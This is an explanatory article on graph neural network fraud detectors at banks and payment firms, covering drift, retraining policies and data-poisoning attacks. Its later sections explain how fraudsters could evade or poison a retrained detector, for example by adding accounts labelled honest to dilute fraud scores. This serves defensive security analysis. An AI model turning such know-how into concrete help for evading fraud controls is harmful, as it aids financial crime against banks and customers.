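# Poisoning graph neural networks that detect fraud: the security risks of retraining on changing transaction data

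## How graph neural networks are used to detect fraud

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network. It scores each item by combining the item's own data with data from the items linked to it. Banks, payment firms and online marketplaces use GNNs to find card fraud, money laundering, dishonest sellers and fake reviews. Fraudsters tend to reuse cards, devices, addresses and helpers, and a model that processes one payment at a time misses those links. Because fraud changes, firms retrain their models on recent activity, some of which fraudsters created. Attackers can exploit this through poisoning, which means changing training data so that the next model makes errors they want.

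### From payments to a graph

A transaction graph is a network whose nodes are accounts, cards, devices or transactions and whose edges are payments or other links between them. An attribute is a fact attached to a node or edge, such as an amount or a date. A label records whether a node turned out to be fraudulent. Designers can choose what the nodes represent based on what they want to catch.

To detect card fraud at eBay, *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) represents every transaction as a node and links it to nodes for its card, email address, shipping address and buyer. Two purchases with the same card are therefore two steps apart in the graph, even if different people made them. The fraud labels apply to transactions rather than accounts because an honest customer's account will contain fraudulent payments once somebody steals the card.

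Detecting money laundering requires labels on accounts. The typical target is a money mule, a bank customer who receives criminal money and passes it on through transfers that each look ordinary. In *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) built a graph from five years of Indian retail-banking records, with about 238 million transactions. Each row in the bank's database became a node, and each reference from one table to another became an edge.

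Public data on real bank payments are scarce, so researchers often test fraud detectors on product reviews. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, built two review graphs that later researchers have reused.

| | Nodes | Edges | Attributes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (Rao and colleagues) | Transactions, buyers, cards or other payment tokens, emails, shipping addresses | A transaction's use of a card, email or address, or its buyer | Risk measures, on transaction nodes only | Transaction: fraudulent or legitimate |
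| Money laundering (Ahmad and Deodhar) | Accounts, transactions, customers, counterparties, branches, addresses, postal codes | References between database tables | The tables' own columns, such as an account's opening date | Account: confirmed mule or not |
| Fake reviews on Yelp (Dou and colleagues) | Reviews | Same author; same product and star rating; same product and month | 32 hand-made measures of each review | Review: filtered as spam by Yelp or recommended |

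The labels vary in quality. A mule label in the bank data is based on an investigation. In the second review graph, which covers Amazon users, a "fraudster" is anyone whose reviews received less than 20% helpful votes. This is a rough proxy for dishonesty.

### Message passing and training

Message passing is the step in which a GNN collects and combines information from neighbouring nodes. The simplest version takes an average. Write $h_v$ for the value that node $v$ holds, $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours and $|N(v)|$ for their number:

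$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \frac{h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u}{1 + |N(v)|}$$

Suppose an account's own data give it a suspicion value of 0.6, and it has two neighbours at 0.9. Its new value is the average, (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8. The neighbours raised the value even though the account's own data did not change.

In practice, GNNs hold a list of numbers for each node and multiply those numbers by weights as they combine them with the numbers of neighbouring nodes. *Graph Neural Networks for Financial Fraud Detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reviews common designs, including the graph attention network, in which training also determines how much each neighbour counts. After two rounds of combining, a node's numbers also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. Ahmad and Deodhar use three rounds. The first reaches an account's own transactions and address, the second reaches other accounts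 at that address, and the third reaches those accounts' activity.

A final layer turns the average of 0.8 into a fraud score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the average by a weight, adds a constant and maps the result to that range, usually with the logistic function. With a weight of 5 and a constant of −3, the average becomes 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1, which the logistic function maps to a score of 0.73.

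Training sets those weights. It starts with arbitrary values, scores the labelled nodes and computes a penalty for each. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(*p*) for a fraudulent node with score *p* and −ln(1 − *p*) for an honest one. Our account at 0.73 has a penalty of 0.31 if its label is "fraud" and 1.31 if its label is "honest". Training then adjusts every weight slightly, including those inside message passing, to lower the total penalty, and repeats this many times. The same account, with the same payments, can therefore raise or lower the scores of similar accounts, depending on its label.

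A model trained in this way is a supervised fraud detector, which finds activity that resembles fraud already labelled in its training data. An anomaly detector flags activity that departs from the usual pattern, often without any examples labelled as fraud. It can catch new schemes, but it also flags a lot of activity that is unusual but not fraudulent. Ahmad and Deodhar suggest an anomaly method for their own bank data because every undiscovered money mule in it is labelled as an honest customer.

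Many systems combine a GNN with another model. *Behavioral graph fraud detection in E-commerce* (2022) describes a GNN that trains without labels on transactions linked by similar user behaviour. Its output is then fed to an ordinary fraud model as extra attributes. *PromoGuardian* (2025), a detector of promotion abuse that ran in production for a week at the Chinese platform Meituan, combines a GNN with a semi-supervised autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and, in this case, also learns from some labels.

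### Measuring a detector

Ahmad and Deodhar kept 14,110 accounts out of training, 373 of them mules. Their GNN, trained once, flagged 405 of these accounts, of which 337 were mules and 68 were honest accounts (false positives). Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 83% (337 of 405). Recall, the share of fraud that the model finds, was 90% (337 of 373). Accuracy is not a useful measure when mules are this rare, because a model that labeled every account "not a mule" would be right for 97.4% of them.

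Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold finds more fraud and usually brings more false positives. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of fraud in the data, here 0.026. The GNN reached 0.815, and a more elaborate one, RelGNN, reached 0.860. Three tree-based models, which received a summary of each account's history but no links, reached 0.72 to 0.73.

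This is probably a clear win for graphs at a bank that can investigate hundreds of accounts, but a small team would benefit less. The best tree model had 99 mules among its hundred highest-scored accounts, while the GNN had 92. The trees fell behind only further down the list. The margin also depends heavily on how the GNN is set up. When Ahmad and Deodhar let their GNN sample more neighbours per account, its PR-AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.815, a gain nearly as large as its whole lead over the trees.

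On other financial data, the graph has not helped. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) re-tested GNNs on Elliptic, a public set of Bitcoin transactions, and kept every node from the test period out of the training graph. A random forest, a standard tree-based model, beat every GNN in the comparison, with an F1 (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.821. With the model held fixed, including the test-period nodes in the training graph changed F1 by 39.5 points. Published GNN results that did not exclude these nodes from training may owe much of their strength to including them.

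Because fraud is rare, precision measured on a sample can also be misleading. Rao and colleagues tested xFraud on a sample that kept all the fraud but only 1% of the honest transactions, which raised the share of fraud from 0.043% to 4.33%. At a strict threshold, precision on the sample was 0.98. Each false positive in the sample represents about a hundred in the full transaction stream, so precision there drops to 0.32. At that level, about one alert in three is real and the model still misses nine frauds in ten, which the eBay team considers acceptable.

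### Rare fraud and honest neighbours

The rarity of fraud also harms training. If almost every label is "honest", a model can keep its total penalty low by calling everyone honest. In *Pick and Choose*, Liu, Ao and colleagues (2021) used two sets of users from an Alibaba credit service, where "fraud" meant failing to repay. One set had 118 good customers for every defaulter, and the other had 142. When the researchers switched off the part that corrects for this imbalance, their GNN flagged nobody.

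Message passing makes the problem worse. Suspicion scores show how this happens when a fraudulent account at 0.9 has six neighbours, one fraudulent at 0.9 and five honest at 0.1. The simple average of all seven scores is 2.3 / 7, or 0.33, so the account now looks fairly innocent. Such neighbourhoods occur by chance when fraud is rare, and fraudsters also create them on purpose.

Some fraudsters deliberately link to many honest parties, for example by posting ordinary reviews, which Dou and colleagues call relation camouflage. Feature camouflage means making one's own attributes look normal. In their Yelp graph, when links connect reviews that give the same product the same star rating, only 5% of a fake review's neighbours are also fake. Fraudsters in payment networks also avoid trading with one another, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the network lacks links that would give them away.

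Fraud can be harder to detect in real payment data than in these test sets. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an 83.2% similarity between fraudsters and honest users on WeChat Pay, Tencent's Chinese payment service, against 41.8% in the Amazon review data. The WeChat Pay fraudsters build up a history of ordinary payments and commit only a little fraud, at random times. A method that does well on Amazon reviews may therefore have much less information to distinguish the two groups on WeChat Pay.

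xFraud's errors on eBay transactions show that dilution can cause both false positives and missed frauds. The model gave one honest purchase a score of 0.972 because its shipping address appeared in many fraudulent transactions, and it missed a fraud surrounded by mostly honest purchases. Rao and colleagues examined 41 transaction neighbourhoods by hand. All six false positives came from neighbourhoods with a single buyer, while six of the eight missed frauds came from neighbourhoods with several buyers. One possible explanation for those six is that somebody had "cultivated" accounts over a long time.

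Two GNNs that recur in the literature are designed to correct each node's neighbourhood before averaging it. CARE-GNN (Dou and colleagues) first uses each node's attributes alone to roughly predict whether it is fraudulent. It then keeps only the neighbours whose predictions are closest to the node's own, and sets the share to keep for each type of edge by trial and error. PC-GNN (Liu and colleagues) picks the rare fraud nodes more often for training and also drops dissimilar neighbours. During training, it adds links between similar nodes that are both labelled as fraud, to replace the links that fraudsters avoid making.

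Both papers report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random honest case, where guessing gives 0.5. On the Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN scored 0.757, while three standard GNNs scored between 0.52 and 0.57. On the two Alibaba credit datasets, PC-GNN scored 0.82 and 0.78, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for CARE-GNN and 0.61 and 0.58 for a plain graph convolutional network. These results are for GNNs trained on fixed data, without retraining. Both methods also depend on labels. CARE-GNN learns from them which neighbours count as similar, and PC-GNN uses them to decide which links to add. A fraudster's account labelled "honest" would therefore distort these choices of neighbours and links.

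### What companies have put into use

In the systems that companies have described, the GNN does not have the last word.

xFraud scores individual transactions. Rules or simpler models first remove the low-risk ones, and the GNN scores what remains. Rao and colleagues propose attaching those scores to the cards, buyers and addresses involved, where they would serve as attributes for later risk models and as variables in rules. They call this a "potential production scenario". The paper therefore documents a design, tested on seven months of eBay data with 1.1 billion nodes, and leaves open whether eBay ever let it influence live payments.

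Yang and colleagues describe a WeChat Pay system that first applies blacklists and rules, then scores users with a GNN, and uses experts' findings in later updates. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model for credit fraud (Weixin Pay is the service's Chinese name). The nodes in its graph are users and risk events, such as a suspicious cash-out, and an edge joins each user to each event they triggered. The graph has billions of nodes and edges and changes daily. The GNN estimates the probability that a user is a credit risk, and the platform combines this estimate with other attributes into a final score for its risk-control modules. Those other attributes could still expose an attacker who misled the GNN.

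Adyen, a Dutch payment company, uses a supervised GNN to score sellers on online marketplaces. Two sellers share an edge if the same card or email address was used to buy from both, and the labels come from the company's records of sellers it blocked for fraud. The system runs every day, takes about two hours and sends risk officers alerts with business figures that help explain them. Adyen reports that its GNNs have consistently outperformed its traditional models but publishes no numbers. Fraud labels can take around a month to arrive, so each daily run can use only the latest labels available.

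## Why fraud detectors have to be retrained

A fraud detector's weights stay fixed after training, but customers and fraudsters keep changing their behavior. This can cause concept drift, a change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and the label, that makes an old model less accurate. Firms respond by retraining all or part of the deployed model on data that include recent activity. How much this helps depends on what has changed and how soon the firm learns which payments were fraudulent.

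### Three kinds of drift

Write $\pi$ for the share of transactions that are fraudulent and $x$ for everything a model receives about a transaction, including data from its neighbours. The mix that the model has to score is

$$P(x) = \pi \, P(x \mid \text{fraud}) + (1-\pi) \, P(x \mid \text{honest})$$

Any part of this can change. The share $\pi$ falls when police break up a gang and rises after a large theft of card numbers. The fraud term changes when fraudsters switch methods, for example from stolen cards to mule accounts. The honest term changes when customers start using a new payment app or shop for Christmas.

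If only the share of fraudulent payments falls, fraud looks the same as before, so a model with a fixed threshold still catches the same proportion of it (its recall). Precision drops because honest payments make up more of the alerts. If fraudsters change their methods, recall can drop. A change in honest behaviour mainly affects the number of false positives.

A firm can correct for a new fraud share without retraining. If the share moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else changes, the odds that a given transaction is fraudulent become

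$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model learned from data in which 11.6% of transactions were fraudulent, and it correctly gives one transaction a 0.5 probability of fraud, or odds of 1 to 1. If the share of fraud falls to 0.3%, those odds are multiplied by about 0.023, and the correct probability becomes about 2%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the firm needs only a new threshold. To set it, the firm must know the new share, which it learns only after a delay.

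### Why a GNN goes out of date

A GNN can score an account that did not exist during training. Its weights are not tied to particular accounts, so a bank can use it to compute a score from the new account's attributes and links. Researchers call such a model inductive. But the weights still reflect how attributes and neighbours related to fraud during the training period.

The account in the previous section has a suspicion value of 0.6, two neighbours at 0.9 and a fraud score of 0.73. If the fraudster starts moving money through two ordinary-looking accounts at 0.2 instead, the average drops from 0.8 to 0.33. The same weights then produce a score of 0.21, even though the account's own data have not changed.

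Ordinary training can make a GNN depend on signals that will not last. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, prove this for a very simple GNN with two attributes per node. The first attribute, averaged over a node's neighbourhood, determines the label apart from random noise. The second merely follows from the labels nearby, with an error that depends on the time or place. A model that should work everywhere would give the first attribute a weight of 1 and ignore the second. Training that minimises average error instead arrives at

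$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much that error varies between settings. If the settings differ a lot, say $\sigma^2 = 8$, the unstable attribute gets a weight of only 0.1. If they hardly differ, both attributes get about 0.5. In a payment network, the unstable attribute could be heavy use of an exchange that launderers happen to favour this year. A GNN fitted to a calm period has little reason to distrust it.

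Wu and colleagues name payment networks as a place where the problem arises, but their proof involves no retraining or financial data. To address the problem, they train on deliberately edited versions of the graph and favour a model that does equally well on all of them. This could slow a fraud detector's loss of accuracy over time, but it cannot provide information about a fraud method that nobody has used yet.

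### Choosing what to retrain on

An update policy sets when a model is retrained and on which data. The main policies differ in how much past data they keep.

| Policy | Starting point | Data for each update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | New weights | All stored history | High cost; old fraud can swamp new fraud |
| Sliding window | New weights | A recent period only | Few fraud examples; older methods drop out |
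| Fine-tuning | Current weights | New data only | The model may lose earlier skills |
| Continual learning | Current weights | New data, with safeguards for old knowledge | More complicated; may require stored customer data |

Full retraining is the simplest approach to reason about, but Deprez, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems*, argue that it is often impractical for banks because computing budgets are limited and regulation can restrict how long a bank stores transactions. Fine-tuning on new data avoids both problems but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses its ability to handle old data. Fraudsters could then rotate between methods, returning to each one after the detector has stopped recognizing it.

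Continual learning tries to prevent a model from forgetting what it learned from earlier data when it is updated. Replay methods keep some old examples and use them again during updates. One of these, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), also adjusts each update so that it should not increase the error on the stored examples. Other methods work out which weights mattered for earlier data and penalise changes to them.

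Deprez and colleagues compared such methods on a GNN that they updated in stages. Their first dataset was synthetic, a simulation from IBM with 5.1 million payments, about 0.1% of them laundering. The GNN learned eight laundering patterns one after another, such as one account paying many others, or money returning to its starting point through a cycle. Write $a_{j,i}$ for the score on pattern $i$ after training on pattern $j$, and $k$ for the number of patterns. Average forgetting is then

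$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\left(a_{i,i} - a_{k,i}\right)$$

or the typical loss between learning a pattern and the end of the sequence. With ten passes over the data for each pattern, plain fine-tuning had an average forgetting of 0.98 on a scale where 1 is total loss. Its average final score was 0.125. That is one eighth, which is what a model gets if it recognises the newest pattern perfectly and the other seven not at all. GEM reduced forgetting to 0.55 and raised the average score to 0.178, which is still poor.

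This design exaggerates the danger for a real bank. Only the first stage contained honest payments, so every later stage pushed the GNN towards giving everything the newest label. A bank's new data, by contrast, always contain far more honest payments than fraud.

On real Bitcoin transactions, the same GNN seemed to forget very little. With ten passes per stage, fine-tuning lost 0.03 in micro-averaged F1 when the researchers divided the data into seven stages and 0.06 when they used 49. But micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy in a task with two labels, and a model that flagged nothing would score about 0.90 here. The fine-tuned GNNs finished at 0.915 and 0.905, so they could have forgotten how to detect most of the fraud without much effect on their scores.

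Keeping all the history does not guarantee a good detector either. On the IBM data, the researchers also kept updating a GNN on all the data up to that point, and it ended up classifying almost every payment as legitimate. The argument for continual learning in fraud detection is therefore, at present, mostly that it saves computing time. ContinualGNN, an earlier system that Deprez and colleagues review, came close to the best methods on the Bitcoin data and took far less time than full retraining.

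### Waiting for labels

Label delay is the time between a transaction and finding out reliably whether it was fraudulent. For card payments, a bank often learns this from a chargeback, the reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it. The cardholder has to notice the payment and complain, and the bank then has to process the claim. In money laundering, the customers who send and receive the money have no reason to complain, so a bank usually learns of it through an investigation, which it opens only if something prompts it to.

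Retraining more often does not make the labels newer. Adyen retrains daily, but its labels can still be a month late. The next part, on undetected fraud, describes an experiment on bank data that uses weekly and fortnightly updates.

Suppose reliable labels take 30 days and a new kind of fraud begins on day 80. A model retrained on day 100 has reliable labels only up to day 70. The firm can leave out the last 30 days, but then the model learns nothing about the new fraud. Or it can include those days and treat every undisputed payment as honest, which teaches the model that the new fraud is normal. The firm can label some payments sooner by investigating them early, but investigators mostly work on payments the current model flags.

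### What happened in the Elliptic data

The Elliptic dataset contains an unusually clear case of sudden drift. Weber, Weidele and colleagues released it in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), with labels from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It has 203,769 nodes, each a Bitcoin transaction, and 234,355 edges, each a flow of money from one transaction to the next. A transaction counts as illicit if its sender belongs to a category such as scams, ransomware or terrorist organisations. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit, and left the rest unlabelled.

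The data cover January 2016 to October 2017 in 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Each step is a single connected group of transactions that all took place within three hours. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports between 1,089 and 7,880 transactions per step. No edge connects one step to another, so a GNN can compare snapshots of the network but cannot follow money from one step to the next.

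Weber and colleagues trained models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. A random forest did best, with an F1 of 0.788. A graph convolutional network (GCN) reached 0.628, and a version that also passed each transaction's own attributes straight to the final layer reached 0.705. EvolveGCN, a temporal GNN whose weights change from step to step, reached 0.720. Adding the GCN's output to the random forest's input attributes raised the forest's F1 slightly, to 0.796.

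At step 43, a dark market (an online marketplace for illegal goods) suddenly closed, and every model did poorly on the steps that followed. The researchers then retrained the random forest after each test step, assuming they knew the true label of every transaction by then. It still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions.

This test retrained a model repeatedly on real financial data, but the model was not a GNN, and the paper reports no such test for one. The forest received perfect labels within about two weeks, which is better information than most firms would get, but it had few new examples of fraud. The first four steps after the closure contained only a few dozen illicit transactions in total, compared with more than 4,000 in the earlier steps. A forest trained on all of them would probably give the new cases little weight. Training on only a short window of recent steps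 would give them more weight but leave very little fraud to learn from.

### A re-test of Elliptic, and its errors

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Saket Maganti's re-test from April 2026, gives a different account of the collapse. Maganti trained each model in ten separate runs on steps 1 to 34 and did not retrain it afterwards. A random forest beat every GNN, with an F1 of 0.821. The best GNN, GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own data with an average over its neighbours, reached 0.689.

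Maganti presents this as a reversal of the published ranking, but Weber and colleagues had already found the forest ahead in 2019. The mistake seems to come from Maganti's table of earlier results, which gives their forest an F1 of 0.64. The F1 scores Weber and colleagues reported for the forest range from 0.694 to 0.796, depending on the attributes.

The same table lists their GNN training as transductive, meaning that the training graph included the test-period transactions without their labels. Weber and colleagues state that they trained the GCN inductively. The difference should not matter for a GCN of the kind they describe. No edge runs from a training step to a test step, so messages from the test period cannot reach the labelled training nodes.

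Transductive training did matter for Maganti's GraphSAGE, which scored only 0.294 with it. Leaked test data normally raises a model's score, but here it lowered the score considerably, so this result is no reason to think that earlier GNN scores were too high. Maganti attributes the drop to messages passing between the training and test periods, but that is impossible because no edges connect them. A more likely cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the GNN's internal values using averages over the whole training graph, including the test period when it is present.

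The paper's most surprising claim is that random links work better than real ones. GraphSAGE scored 0.290 with the real edges and 0.380 after Maganti shuffled them. The introduction calls this test inductive, and the methods section says that it used random mini-batches, which train the model on small random samples of nodes. Neither description fits the numbers:

| GraphSAGE on the real edges | F1 | Precision | ROC-AUC |
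|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-shuffling test | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.847 |
| Transductive training | 0.294 | 0.182 | 0.846 |
| Inductive training | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.928 |

The mini-batch version scored 0.697 in an earlier draft, so it does not match either. The shuffling test very probably used transductive training, although this is not stated in the text. If so, shuffling the edges helped a GNN that was already failing, and the test is no evidence that real payment links harm a GNN trained inductively.

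The comparison between the forest and the GNNs is more reliable. Maganti used each GNN's F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training it, which a real operator could not do. This should have favoured the GNNs, but the forest still performed better.

### Did fraud become rarer, or did it change?

Maganti attributes the collapse after step 42 to the rarity of illicit transactions, whose share fell from an average of 11.6% over the training steps to 0.3% in the lowest single step (three of 960 transactions). The share was 1.8% in step 43, right after the closure, and had returned to 11.8% by step 49. Maganti also links the fall to events of 2018 and 2019, including a slump in cryptocurrency prices. However, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, matched the data to the public Bitcoin ledger and found that the last transactions date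 from 2 October 2017, before those events.

Rarity alone would also have left recall unchanged. In Maganti's step-by-step results for GraphSAGE, recall fell from 0.360 in step 42 to 0.056 in step 43. It was still only 0.040 in step 49, when illicit transactions were as common as in training. The illicit transactions themselves must have changed. Maganti disagrees because the attributes of transactions as a whole barely changed, but most transactions are legitimate, so a measure of all of them could easily fail to show even a complete change in the illicit ones.

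These step-by-step figures are shaky. The average recall for step 46 is 0.013, but with only three illicit transactions to find, the lowest possible nonzero average over ten runs is 0.033. The recalls are also too low to produce the recall of 0.670 that Maganti reports for the main GraphSAGE model, so they probably come from another run. The labelled transactions per step add up to 14,650, but the stated total is 16,670. The general decline is still credible, because Weber and colleagues saw the same collapse in several models, and Deprez and colleagues also attribute it to a sudden change in the attributes of illicit transactions.

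The two explanations are easier to separate in a related dataset, Elliptic++, which labels Bitcoin addresses (roughly like account numbers) instead of single transactions. Liang and colleagues tested a random forest on it without retraining. When training and test addresses came from the same periods, F1 was 0.846. When every test address first appeared after the training period, F1 fell to 0.257. The illicit share was almost the same in both periods (5.4% and 5.3%), so something other than rarity caused the drop.

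All results measured on Elliptic have a further complication. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what the dataset's anonymous attributes mean and found that the usual training and test sets are not properly separate. Many attributes that seem to describe one transaction summarise the addresses involved, as Liang and colleagues explain, and use information from beyond the training period. Transactions that share an address can therefore share these values, and a model can do well by recognising an address from the training set.

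Memorisation may explain part of the collapse. If the models had partly memorised addresses connected to the dark market, its closure would have removed the transactions they recognised best. The closure would still be an example of concept drift, but it would be weaker evidence of how launderers change their methods.

### What retraining can repair

Changes in honest behaviour should be the easiest for a detector to learn, because honest payments are plentiful and most unchecked payments are honest. A few weeks of recent data can teach a model that a new payment app is normal. None of the experiments above isolates this case, so this expectation is based on the amount of data available.

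A change in the fraud share is harder to deal with than the odds-correction formula suggests. In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) retrained a logistic regression, a simple model without message passing, at each Elliptic step and chose its alert threshold, using the previous ten steps for both. They counted a missed illicit transaction as ten and a false alert as one, and these weighted errors averaged 202 per step. The best possible threshold, which they could calculate only afterwards, would have reduced the average to 134.

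Bhatt and Sharma then reset the threshold on more recent data alone. Using the last two steps raised the cost to 222, because so few cases gave a noisy estimate. Using the last three, five or seven steps gave between 197 and 202, hardly better than before. Retraining XGBoost, a stronger tree-based model, cut the average cost to 114, but the best threshold would have cut it to 61. The threshold still lagged behind changes in the data. Label delay would make it lag further in practice, since they assumed that labels from the previous step were already available.

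Retraining is weakest against new fraud methods, because a model can learn a method only after somebody has identified enough examples of it. Weber's forest failed even with perfect labels. Retraining should work better when the new method is common and victims report it quickly, as with a wave of stolen cards. It will work worst for laundering through a few accounts, where nobody complains and an investigation may take months. Until the new fraud is labeled, each retraining can add more of it to the data as apparently honest activity.

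## What counts as poisoning

Poisoning is a deliberate attempt to weaken a model through its training data. Fraud that a firm mistakes for honest activity can also weaken its next model, but this counts as poisoning only if someone intended the damage. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) traces the danger to an assumption behind most training that the training data are representative of the data the model will process later. An attacker who controls some of the training data can make that assumption false.

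### An optimisation problem with two levels

The attacker moves first and picks a changed version of the training graph. The firm then fits its model to that graph without knowing about the change. The attacker's gain depends on how the fitted model treats later transactions. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. For a detector that a firm retrains and then uses on new transactions, the problem becomes

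$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \; U\big(f_{\theta^*}, H\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta, \hat G\big)$$

- $G$ is the training graph without the attack, including its attributes and labels, and $\hat G$ is the attacker's changed version.
- $\Phi(G)$ is the set of changed graphs within the attacker's reach. The perturbation budget limits its size.
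- $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the total training penalty, such as cross-entropy. The weights with the lowest penalty are $\theta^*$.
- $H$ is the set of later transactions that the retrained model scores.
- $U$ is the attacker's gain, for example the number of frauds in $H$ that score below the alert threshold.

Suppose 40 accounts in the training data behave alike, and 30 of them are labeled "fraud". If the model gives all 40 the same score, cross-entropy is lowest when that score equals the share of fraud labels, 30/40 or 0.75. An attacker then adds 20 accounts that behave the same way, and the bank labels them "honest". The best score drops to 30/60, or 0.5. With an alert threshold of 0.6, the retrained model misses every later account of this kind, even though training worked as intended.

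In evasion, the attacker changes the transactions that the model scores, and the weights stay fixed:

$$\max_{\hat H \in \Phi(H)} \; U\big(f_{\theta_0}, \hat H\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_0 = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta, G\big)$$

The fraudster in the previous section, whose score fell from 0.73 to 0.21, practised evasion by moving money through ordinary-looking accounts. The attacker in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) also practises evasion. The paper tests GNNs with fixed weights on synthetic transaction graphs of about 49,000 edges, and defends them with adversarial training, which creates a newly attacked graph at every training step and trains the GNN on it. The training graph then contains hostile changes, but this is not poisoning because the defender chose them and knows the correct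 labels.

Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion because each candidate change produces a different trained model. The attacker also cannot test every combination of changes, because a network of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and there are roughly 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of those pairs and add or remove the edge. Zügner and Günnemann therefore estimate how much each single change would raise the error after training, make the most harmful one, and repeat until they reach the limit on changes. Their attacker does not know the correct labels of the nodes that the model will score, so it has to increase a substitute measure, such as the error on the labelled training nodes.

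### What many poisoning experiments measure

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, describe poisoning and evasion with a single formula. The model learns its weights from the changed graph in poisoning and from the original graph in evasion, but it scores the changed graph in both cases. A poisoning experiment of this type therefore combines two kinds of damage, because the attack alters both the weights and the neighbourhoods that the model collects information from.

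One of the best-known results comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, in which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) tried to make a GNN misclassify single nodes, mainly in networks of scientific papers. The total number of edges and attributes they could change for each target was the target's number of links plus two. They chose the changes using a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, trained on the original graph. On the Cora network, changing the target's own links and attributes made a graph convolutional network misclassify almost every target, both with fixed weights and after retraining.

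The attack survives retraining. But the target's links were still altered when the retrained model scored it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the new weights. The same limitation applies to Zügner and Günnemann's later attack, which aimed to lower overall accuracy. It made GNNs do worse than a simple model that ignores links. This experiment also used only one round of training on the changed graph and no financial data.

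For a fraud detector, the more useful quantity is

$$\text{poisoning effect} = U\big(f_{\theta^*}, H\big) - U\big(f_{\theta_0}, H\big)$$

Both models score the same later transactions, and only their training data differ. Anything an attacker could have achieved by evasion alone drops out.

Changing a model's input cannot always be separated from changing its training data. In transductive training, the training graph includes the accounts to be scored. Zügner and colleagues point out that a fraudster who changes one of these accounts therefore changes the input and the training data at once. A bank can keep the two separate if it trains on past months and scores new accounts afterwards.

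### What the attacker wants

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks by whether they cause missed threats or false alarms, and by whether they aim at one case or many. Applied to fraud, this gives several quite different attackers:

| Aim | Wanted error | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| One account missed | A low score for a chosen account | A money mule with a large transfer ahead |
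| One method missed | Low scores for all fraud of a certain kind | A gang that uses this method repeatedly |
| Honest customers flagged | High scores for chosen or random honest accounts | A dishonest seller who wants a rival blocked |
| General loss of accuracy | Errors of every kind | A saboteur, or a gang that wants the firm to switch the model off |

The security literature does not use its terms for attacks consistently. Barreno and colleagues call an attack that blocks honest users an "availability" attack. For NIST (2025), the US standards institute, availability poisoning typically means making the whole model perform worse.

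Lowering a model's overall accuracy is probably the least attractive aim for a fraudster, because NIST expects ordinary performance measures to reveal it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) makes a similar point about finished models from outside suppliers, most of which would fail the buyer's validation after such an attack. A bank can run the same check on a model it trained itself, but it needs correct labels for recent transactions, which arrive late. Even with correct labels, the check could miss an attack that hides one fraud method from the model if that method accounts for a small share of the test cases.

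### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and uses white-box attacks to test the worst case.

In Zügner and Günnemann's grey-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the target model and relies on a surrogate, but sees every node, edge and training label. A fraudster could learn the general design of a GNN from public sources, but would not have the bank's confidential customer records and fraud labels. The 2018 attack also worked when its attacker saw only part of the graph, though a fraudster who knows a few dozen accounts in a network of millions is in a much weaker position.

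Researchers also tend to give attackers generous control over the data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) allows them to add or delete edges and nodes and to give new nodes any attributes. Fraudsters can open accounts and make payments, but they cannot normally delete old payments from the bank's records. They also have less control over attributes, especially those the bank verifies, such as a customer's age.

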